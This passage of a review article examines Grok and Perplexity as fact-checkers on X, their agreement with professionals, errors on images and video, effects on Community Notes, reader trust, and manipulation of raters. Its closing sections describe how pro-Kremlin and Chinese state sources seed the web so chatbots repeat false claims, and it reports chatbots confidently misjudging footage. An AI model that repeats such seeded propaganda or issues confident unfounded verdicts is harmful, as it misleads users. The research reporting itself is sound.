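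Most posts that people ask Grok about never get a visible Community Note. Wack and Warren waited seven months before checking the 29,294 posts in their main sample, and found that 84.4% had no note and only 3.3% had a visible one. For people who asked about posts without a visible note, Grok's answer was the only check on X itself.

### Who asks, and how often

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to count every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They found 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. Most requests were about politics, economics and current events.

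Press accounts give a different number because the paper has changed. In January 2026, Indicator reported almost 1.4 million requests, based on an earlier version. Rand announced the version with 1.67 million on 3 February. The latest version, from September 2026, has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren cite its count as 1,555,275. Indicator also gave a figure of 447,083, which seems to cover only the most common way of asking Grok.

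People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research with professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same difference in accuracy. But people choose which posts to question, so these ratings don't show how accurate either party's posts are overall.

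Bobek and colleagues looked at everything people asked Grok, in all languages. Just over half of the requests weren't in English. Requests for information made up 36.6% of the total, and requests to verify something made up 17.8%. The share of verification requests is more than twice that in Renault and colleagues' data, probably because the two teams defined a fact-checking request differently and covered different periods.

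Few people used Grok regularly in those first months. Of all users in the sample, 76.8% asked only once and 1.46% asked five times or more. A random sample misses some requests, so some of the people counted as asking once had probably asked more often. People who asked repeatedly wanted help with an argument in 18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for people who asked once. Migliarini and colleagues also found that users often called on Grok to settle political disputes. One user asked which of three candidates a Nigerian voter should choose on competence and credibility, a question no fact-check can settle, and Grok picked Peter Obi.

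Some requests are jokes or taunts. Claude Haiku classified 24.4% of the requests in Wack and Warren's sample as rhetorical or not asking anything, while Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. Even so, use has grown. Scaling up Wack and Warren's 10% sample gives an estimate of about 479,000 requests in two months from a handful of phrases. That is more than Indicator's figure for the most common wording over half a year.

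### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues tested the answers by hiring professional fact-checkers to rate posts that both bots had answered. In the February version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok's replies matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time, and the difference between their rate and the bots' was statistically significant.

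In the latest version of Wack and Warren's study, which covers 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the three fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The gap was larger in an earlier version, but more than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing with one another less often.

These percentages measure agreement with individual fact-checkers, not accuracy. The ratings were true, false or uncertain, and a bot that answered "false" when one expert chose "false" and another chose "uncertain" would match only one of them. But a bot can also match individual fact-checkers as often as they match one another and still do much worse than the group. If all three gave the same rating to 39% of the posts and split two to one on the rest, any two of them would agree 59% of the time, as in the study. A bot that always sided with the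 majority would then match a fact-checker 80% of the time, far more often than Grok did.

Grok did better when Renault and colleagues used it through its API, which lets developers send questions to the model directly. The API versions agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, even by the higher standard of the February version. This suggests that the model could give better answers than the public reply bot does, perhaps because the bot has to answer quickly and briefly. Tests through the API may therefore make the replies on X look more reliable than they are.

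The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post "true" and the other rated it "false." Agreement was higher in Wack and Warren's 2026 data, where a Perplexity model confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But these figures exclude claims that Perplexity couldn't settle and posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer. Two models that search the same web pages can also agree by making the same mistake.

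Grok rarely declines to answer. Haiku classified the answers on 20.0% of posts as mixed and on 2.1% as refusals or evasions. Two people who read a set of 100 answers counted six and seven refusals, while Haiku counted one in the same set, so it probably missed some. Even 7% seems low, because the posts are often only hours old and the evidence may not exist yet.

Readers often can't check Grok's answers. Only 30.4% of them gave a link or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. X holds these replies to a lower standard than AI-written notes, which must include a link.

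### Effects on belief

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Seeing a fact-check by one of the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. When the researchers named the model, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

Grok's name therefore seems to have political associations that Perplexity's doesn't, which fits the difference in who asks each bot. Every reply on X shows the bot's name, so the results with the name visible are more realistic. All participants in the experiment also saw the fact-check, whereas a typical reply on X gets a few dozen views, so the total effect on X is probably much smaller than the effect on each reader suggests.

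### Images and video

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), is the best-known test of Grok in a crisis, though it is now old. It examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half were about misinformation and verification.

An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged people to check it with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 answers, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute. Before a note appeared on the post, 31% of the answers said the video showed real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that did not appear in the video.

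Grok's answers improved as soon as the note became visible. It began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to say the video was not authentic, though a few later answers still called the footage real. Grok also did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

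Newer models still make the same kinds of mistake. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models about the claims it was checking, shortly before it published each article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Of the 33 it found before publication, 27 involved images or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

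Grok appears in 23 of those 33 entries, more than twice as many as any other model. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Professional fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that have already fooled people. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API and sent links to social media posts instead of the images. These choices could explain some of the failures, although someone who tags Grok on X also points it to a post.

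Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website had "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when articles with the right answers were already online. Such articles help, as every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself when Full Fact asked again after the article came out. The models still made six errors in Full Fact's second round, including a new one in which Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

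Grok relied on fact-checkers in the same way during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Mentions rose from three on the day before the attack to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second, and reached 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April. Many were about a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 160 children and five staff members. Some posts claimed genuine footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh had traced key videos to Minab.

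ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to detect manipulated material, but doesn't say how often. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, writes that Grok confidently spread false information about the strikes on Iran and the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia. He advises against trusting Grok on breaking news or images of conflict, but says its assessments may be more right than wrong on average.

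Chatbots seem to handle false stories better when the question doesn't depend on recognising an image. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and put them to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) says in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Government propaganda often repeats the same story for weeks, which gives fact-checkers time to publish an answer that a chatbot can find. People ask about an unfamiliar video of a fire in its first hours, before fact-checkers have published such an answer.

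### Did Grok displace note writers?

Contributors wrote far fewer notes after Grok arrived. According to NBC News, they wrote nearly 120,000 in January 2025 and fewer than 60,000 in May. Renault and colleagues suggest that chatbots may substitute for notes more than they complement them, but say that their data don't show cause and effect.

Zhou and Hou tried to measure the effect of Grok's launch on Community Notes in a working paper that Indicator summarised. They used the three months before the launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the following three months. That baseline weakens the comparison because it includes the record number of notes in January, and some decline from that peak was likely anyway.

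The timing also suggests that Grok was not the main cause of the fall in notes. NBC found that the fall began in February, before Grok started answering in replies on 7 March. Elon Musk claimed in February, without evidence, that governments and the media were gaming Community Notes, which may have discouraged contributors. Visits to X fell by only 6%, from about 4.7 billion in January to 4.4 billion in May, which is far too little to explain why the number of notes halved.

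Contributors also saw a smaller share of their English notes published, down from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Study finds most of X’s Community Notes never see the light of day*. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* (2025) reported signs of fatigue among contributors and suggested that Grok could speed up the decline. Grok seems more likely to speed up the decline than to have started it.

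It seems unlikely that Grok kept drawing large numbers of people away from writing notes. In the R Street Institute's data, people wrote about as many notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026 as in May 2025, even as requests to Grok multiplied. Grok may have caused a one-time drop in the spring of 2025, when some people discovered an easier way to get an answer.

In Wack and Warren's data, notes that defend a post as accurate fell by 40% between 2024 and 2025, from about 250,000 to 151,000, while notes that call a post misleading fell by 17%. Grok may explain the difference, because someone who wants to defend a post can get a public reply from Grok confirming it within a minute, whereas X never displays notes that defend a post as accurate. But 2024 was also a US election year, with more partisan arguments over posts, so the difference may be unrelated to Grok.

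Comparing posts doesn't settle whether Grok displaces notes. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of times people tagged Grok under a post and the post's chances of getting a note request or a Helpful note. But if Grok draws people away from the notes programme altogether, it would affect even posts where nobody tagged it, so the comparison could miss the effect. A better test would check whether non-paying users requested more notes during periods when X restricted Grok to paying subscribers. Researchers would have to allow for the big news events that cause those restrictions.

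Grok now also helps notes get written, because a user's question to it can flag a post for AI note writers. Visible notes in turn give Grok a reliable source to cite, as in the case of the airport video. If chatbots did drive contributors away, the chatbots' own answers would probably get worse.

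## Whether readers trust and believe machine-written checks

Readers seem to believe accurate corrections from AI about as readily as those from people, even though many say they trust AI less. A reader can believe a correction, trust its source, or think it was decided fairly without doing the other two. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. The labels still reduced sharing by more than 16% among people who had little trust in fact-checkers.

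### Explanations and bare warnings

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the participant's group, each misleading post came with a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, a real Helpful note from X, or nothing. Participants rated how much they trusted the fact-check and how misleading the post seemed, and the researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

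| What appeared with the post | Average trust in the fact-check | Increase in how misleading the post seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 0.071 |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 0.060 |
| Community note | 0.63 | 0.096 |

People trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert flag, so the note's advantage probably came from its explanation and not from being attributed to the community. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the experiment did not compare the notes with explanations written by professionals.

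Supporters of both parties trusted notes more than expert flags. The difference in trust was smallest (0.023) among Trump supporters reading a correction of a post that favoured their own side, compared with 0.064 among Biden supporters reading a correction of a post that favoured theirs.

In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) asked 102 X users how likely claims about homelessness were to be true, before and after showing them either community notes or Reuters fact-checks. Average belief in the false claims fell from 55.0% to 47.4% with the notes and from 55.4% to 49.2% with the fact-checks. Vu and Saling call the two equally effective in their subtitle, but groups of 51 people are too small to rule out a real difference. They chose homelessness partly because it isn't very politically charged, and distrust of experts may matter more on divisive subjects.

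People wrote the corrections in both experiments. If the explanation matters more than the source, clear explanations written by a model should also persuade readers, including when they are wrong.

### When the model is wrong or unsure

In an earlier experiment, the team behind the PolitiFact test measured the effect of a model's mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes how they showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment under each headline, some saw fact-checks by people, and others saw only the headlines.

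The main measure was discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. The human fact-checks raised average discernment by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance.

The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which caught most of the false headlines but could confirm very few of the true ones:

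| Headlines | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points. Readers also believed the two false headlines it was unsure about more, by 9.1 points, perhaps because they took its doubt as a sign that the headlines might be true. Together, these changes account for about three quarters of the drop in average discernment. The analysis was exploratory and used only six headlines, so the exact size of each change is uncertain.

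ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines had no significant effect on belief. Even the human fact-checks hardly changed belief in false headlines. They helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points. ChatGPT could rarely do this because it confirmed only three true headlines. Community Notes can't do it either, since X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

The experiment's results therefore mostly reflect the quality of the checks and reveal little about readers' attitudes to AI. A current model with web search would confirm many more true headlines, and the newer checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. But wrong verdicts remain a danger, since even GPT-5.4 often failed to recognise claims that PolitiFact had rated true.

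DeVerna and colleagues also let some participants choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment. When people chose to see it, they were more likely to believe false headlines, even those ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. But they may have chosen to check headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the checks backfired. The same problem affects any comparison between X users who ask Grok about a post and those who don't.

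### What an AI label does

An AI label often lowers people's opinion of a text. In a 480-person experiment reported in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), participants thought AI fact-checks were of lower quality than human ones. Fact-checks credited to a person and an AI working together got higher ratings. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label also made other kinds of text seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults.

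The lower ratings may partly reflect extra trust in human work. *Label Over Logic* (2026) tested how labels affect trust in arguments in online comments. Average trust was 3.69 for comments with a human label, 2.88 for those with an AI label, and 2.71 for those with no label. The human label clearly raised trust, while the AI label made no significant difference.

AI labels have less effect on what people believe. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, 1,601 US residents read messages about public policy, and labels naming AI as the writer did not make the messages less persuasive. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, tested fact-checks in three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks still helped people tell true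 claims from false ones when the label mentioned AI, even if they did not already view AI favourably. In some cases, knowing that AI was involved made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-check.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which political group responds best to AI fact-checkers. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports on two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and focused more on the news source's reputation.

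Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans an imitation of Facebook with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the false posts that had no label. Labels from AI reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, labels from other users by 2.1, and labels from fact-checkers by 1.0. The effect of AI labels was statistically different from that of fact-checkers' labels, but not from that of other users' labels.

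In Hegemann's study, fact-checkers' labels reduced engagement by a significant 1.5 points when she included participants who had not engaged with any post, so her conclusion that fact-checkers had no influence on engagement is too strong. Her measure also counts a comment attacking a false post as engagement, so it doesn't measure belief.

The Colorado experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, while Hegemann collected her data in September 2025. Attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than other fact-checkers, which fits Chae and Tewksbury's result, but she didn't test this. The particular AI also matters, as Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks attributed to Grok but not to those attributed to Perplexity.

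Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, also found that ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines had a similar effect on people of different politics. They showed these assessments to some of their 1,000 participants and gave others labels from Ground News, which classifies news by political leaning. The Ground News labels were less persuasive among conservatives. Despite the paper's title, Ground News raised the average accuracy rating slightly more than ChatGPT did. The two also gave different information, since a story's political leaning doesn't show whether it is true.

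Many readers of Community Notes may never see an AI label. According to Miller and colleagues, purple text marks AI notes on the contributors' rating form and on each note's detail page. Someone who reads the note under a post without opening it could easily assume a person wrote it. The findings of the label experiments may therefore apply more to raters than to ordinary readers, and raters on X have liked AI notes slightly more than human ones.

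### Expectations and prior beliefs

Readers' trust in AI matters less than one might expect when a correction conflicts with their politics. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) told 302 Americans that a fall in gun ownership had brought Kentucky's violent crime rate to a 50-year low. They then showed all the participants an AI fact-checker's correction that gun ownership had not changed.

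Before seeing the correction, participants guessed that an AI fact-checker would be right about 70% of the time, though their guesses varied widely. Afterwards, liberals and supporters of gun control still believed the false claim more than conservatives and opponents of gun control did. People who trusted AI found the checker more reliable but weren't significantly less likely to believe the false claim.

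In a second study, Amaddio and colleagues told 1,072 people that the checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Those who heard the higher figure believed the false claim about half a point less on a scale from −3 to 3, and their prior views had roughly a third less influence. Everyone saw the correction, so the studies can't show how much the correction itself helped.

X could try to use this effect by publishing an accuracy rate for its AI notes, but it would first need an independent audit.

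Explaining how an AI checker works may also raise doubts. In an experiment with 291 Americans, *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that trust depended on whether people saw machines as objective and precise or as lacking human judgement. The second view was more common when the system based its verdict on evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news, even though people understood the evidence-based approach better. AI note writers also work from evidence, so readers who learned more about them might trust them less.

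### Who people want to decide

For *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025), Martel, Berinsky and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. Participants had to imagine disagreeing with the decision, because a procedure is legitimate only if people accept it when it goes against them. They rated different decision-makers on five questions, including whether each was fair and whether it should have the authority to decide. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

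| Decision-maker | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| 30 people from a representative pool who pass a knowledge test and discuss the content | 4.2 |
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three ordinary people, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
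| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Respondents rated an algorithm as only slightly more legitimate than a coin flip. Republicans, Democrats and independents gave similar ratings to the algorithm and the other options without a jury, but they disagreed more about experts. Republicans considered the best juries of ordinary people more legitimate than the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts and independents rated the two about equally. Even Republicans preferred experts to a small jury of untested laypeople, which is a reason to doubt that Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers reflected what Republicans wanted.

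Survey respondents rated a generic algorithm in the summer of 2023, so people might rate a current language model higher. They might also mind less if an algorithm only proposed corrections for people to decide on, as on X, but the survey didn't include that option.

### Does "community" require human authors?

X bases its case for AI-written notes on approval by human raters, which Li and colleagues consider the source of a note's legitimacy. They add that people can still write notes on subjects the AI writers overlook.

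Indicator argued in May 2026 that this misses the purpose of the programme, which X had introduced as a way to "broaden the range of voices" against misinformation. It objected that X had handed over a project meant to involve people to bots and their operators. On this view, writing the notes helps make the programme a community, because raters can only accept or reject what someone has proposed. Indicator also said that the AI writers' choice of languages and topics reflected biases in how they were set up.

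Keith Coleman replied for X that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display. He also said some of the most active contributors had asked for new features for AI writers, which X had added. That growth shows that raters with different views approve of many AI notes, but it also depends on how many notes the bots submit, and it doesn't show whether readers know or care who wrote them.

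The survey by Martel and colleagues partly supports X's argument. People accepted decisions by ordinary citizens as readily as decisions by experts when the group was large, representative and qualified. Community Notes meets part of this standard, since a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. However, its volunteers are not a representative sample and don't have to pass a knowledge test.

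Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted a community flag slightly less than an expert flag, which is evidence that trust doesn't come mainly from the raters. Participants might have trusted the community flag more if they had known that people with opposing views agreed on it. But if readers mostly respond to the explanation, they may trust a good AI note without thinking about who approved it. X would then keep their trust even if human approval became a formality, so their trust isn't proof that the procedure is fair.

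None of these experiments varied both the writer and the approver of a correction. A better test would show everyone the same note and vary only whether a person or an AI wrote it and whether a politically mixed group had approved it. Researchers could then ask readers whether they believe the note, trust its source, and would accept the procedure if they disagreed with the result.

X could put the AI label under the post itself without waiting for such a test. Cameron Martel told Glauser that people are likely to trust community notes if the process behind them is transparent and reasonable. X publishes its scoring code and data, but few readers will look there to find out who wrote a note. A label under the post might make readers trust the notes less, but X can hardly argue that readers accept AI authorship if many of them don't know about it.

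Human authorship may also help keep volunteers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people could lose their sense of ownership if AI writes most of the notes, and that raters might leave along with the writers. If raters left, the human approval on which X bases its case would come from a smaller and possibly less varied group.

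## Manipulation of raters, sources and requests

Outsiders can try to influence the ratings that decide which notes appear, the web pages that models read, and the requests that determine which posts get checked. Journalists have documented small campaigns to vote notes down, and researchers have repeatedly found state propaganda in chatbots' answers. There is much less evidence about manipulated requests.

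### A minority casts most of the ratings

Small groups can affect notes because relatively few people do most of the rating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that 20% of the raters had cast roughly 80% of the ratings. In a sample of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest and kept returning to posts by the same authors.

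Nudo and colleagues ran X's published scoring code with some raters removed. In many cases, whether a note appeared depended on a few dozen very active raters. Anyone who rates thousands of notes will affect many results, so this doesn't mean those raters did anything wrong. But it suggests that a manipulation campaign wouldn't have to be large, and that losing a few regular volunteers could change what readers see.

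### How bias hides helpful notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's scoring code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve to appear. They simulated 20,000 notes, each with a known true helpfulness, and 10,750 raters, and matched the number of ratings per person and per note to X's data.

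In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm left out only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. With realistic numbers of ratings, it left out roughly 40% or more, even though all the raters were honest. Part of the loss probably occurs because the formula is conservative about notes with few ratings.

When some raters were much more generous than others, the algorithm hid over 80% of the helpful notes. When the notes themselves were strongly partisan, almost 80% of the notes it displayed should not have appeared. Both kinds of error became more common when people mostly rated notes that shared their politics, and less common when they mostly rated notes from the other side. X could therefore reduce errors by getting people to rate notes they wouldn't have chosen.

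These percentages can exaggerate the errors, because a displayed note counts as an error even if it falls just short of the required helpfulness. In runs without polarisation or manipulation, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ideal selection. Truong and colleagues also judged notes by the core score, without most of the safeguards that X has added.

Truong and colleagues then introduced raters who deliberately voted down helpful notes from one side. These raters could hide nearly all the targeted notes when they made up 5 to 20% of all raters, depending on how biased the others were. Notes from the other side appeared as usual. The researchers call this a small minority, but 5% of everyone who has rated a note on X would be 65,000 people. The number would be lower in practice because many of them are no longer active.

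X could detect a campaign on that scale from a drop in the share of targeted notes that appeared, which fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulation. But to notice the drop, X would need to know which side each note favoured, and the algorithm's own estimates of this became less accurate as errors increased.

### Campaigns against notes

The best-documented campaign involved only five accounts. Indicator found that they had worked together during the 2024 British election to protect 84 posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. The five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on these posts and wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed.

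Indicator found the group by analysing patterns in notes and ratings. The accounts sometimes used identical text, and two of them were active almost exclusively during the election. Nobody has established who ran them.

An unusually high share of the notes the five accounts targeted lost Helpful status, but the group did not always succeed, and some of its objections were correct. Other Conservative supporters may have disliked the same notes, so the five accounts' votes may not have decided the outcome. Indicator cites the simulations by Truong and colleagues as evidence that a small group can be effective, but five accounts are far fewer than 5% of all raters. Nudo and colleagues' result about a few dozen very active people is more relevant.

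CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a note disappeared after the account Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it. The note had corrected the account's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. CJR searched Telegram for phrases such as "please rate this community note" and found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but many notes lose Helpful status without a campaign, because more people rate them once they are visible.

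Democrats have also been accused of manipulation. The Federalist (2024), a conservative American outlet, quoted a user of the Harris presidential campaign's Discord chat server who wanted volunteers to "block [community notes] we don't like". One user's message doesn't show that the campaign organised this or that any note disappeared as a result.

### X's defences against coordinated rating

In a study written mostly by X's own team, Selvam and colleagues found that small coordinated groups can manipulate the core scoring rule. They also describe several safeguards that X runs alongside the rule, including one it added because of the study.

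Some people rate a note because they come across it while using X, and others because X asks them to, through a notification or a feed of notes that need help. The new safeguard recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X asked for and compares it with the score based on all ratings. If the two differ too much, the note can't become Helpful. A group that directs its members to particular notes still can't choose whom X asks, so the safeguard should remain useful even though its code is public.

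X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change a lot. A group becomes easier to detect as its members rate more of the same notes. But volunteers who share opinions and interests may also rate alike, so X has to avoid assuming that every such group is coordinated.

To be labelled Helpful, a note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the main line of disagreement, and sometimes more. In another check, X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must collect more ratings. That 0.1% is about 1,300 people if X counts everyone who has ever rated a note.

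Most of these checks can only stop or delay a note's appearance, which protects readers from notes that shouldn't be shown. But the campaigns journalists have reported were all attempts to hide notes. Of the safeguards described here, only the detection of similar ratings could also restore a note that a group had voted down. Selvam and colleagues tested only the core rule, so their results don't show how well the full set of safeguards works.

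Stronger defences also have drawbacks. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest volunteers, and requiring more ratings would further delay notes that often appear too late.

### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

Models can also pick up false claims from the pages they read. The best-known suspected source is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, Community Notes and chatbots' answers. CheckFirst, the Finnish company that worked on the investigation, concludes in its summary, *“Pravda” Network*, that Community Notes was not adequately addressing the network's content on X.

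Researchers have measured the problem in different ways. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) asked four chatbots about claims the Pravda network had spread. Maristany de las Casas (*Talking points*, 2025), for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted how often chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) cover false claims in the news generally. Lin and Blachez (*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, 2026), also for NewsGuard, tested chatbots on pro-China claims.

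| Audit | Date | What was counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, on Pravda claims | March 2025 | Repeated the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, on news claims | August 2025 | Repeated the false claim | 35% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | Cited a source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| NewsGuard, on news claims | January 2026 | Repeated the false claim | Over 28% |
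| Lin and Blachez | July 2026 | Repeated the false claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, with NewsGuard | July 2026 | Failed to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |

The table doesn't show whether chatbots are improving, because the audits used different claims, questions and definitions of failure. An answer can cite a state outlet without repeating anything false. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. In one such answer, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

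The questions were also harder than most that people ask. Half of NPR's questions assumed that the false story was true, and Google objected that such queries are rare. The first page of ordinary search results was more likely than the chatbots' answers to contain nothing that challenged the false story. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either the chatbots or ordinary search.

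### Planted stories or missing information?

NewsGuard attributed its 33% figure to a deliberate effort to fill the web with false stories for chatbots to find, a tactic often called "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues think a shortage of reliable pages, or "data void", explains it better. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full list, and including in the figure answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

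In their own test, they put 13 questions to the chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers, 34 of which cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered questions from the ten about obscure claims, rather than the three about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Even on the five questions adapted from NewsGuard's report, only 14 of 160 answers cited a Pravda site.

Only four of the 34 answers used the site to support the false claim, but about ten others treated it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make propaganda look like ordinary journalism. Just one explicitly warned that the site spread disinformation.

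These results show when chatbots cite the network, but they don't rule out deliberate seeding. An invented event creates its own data void, because reliable outlets have no reason to report on something that didn't happen. A campaign aimed at chatbots would therefore also succeed mostly with obscure stories. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that data voids and deliberate seeding both contribute. The test was also small, with only 13 different questions asked on one day.

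The other audits support the view that chatbots do worse when reliable reporting is scarce. Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated 35% of pro-China claims about Taiwan but 20% of those about the West, probably because international media report less on local Taiwanese news. Asked in Mandarin, Mistral's chatbot confirmed a false story that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In English, it said there was no credible evidence of the petition.

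Established state media may be a bigger problem than the Pravda network. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 18% of the 300 answers that Maristany de las Casas examined, but only two of the links were to Pravda sites.

### Search results and training data

A developer can block known propaganda sites when a model searches the web, but the model can still find the same text elsewhere. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani website had republished. Mistral told NewsGuard that it blocks untrustworthy sites, yet its chatbot repeated false claims in 38% of answers across two languages.

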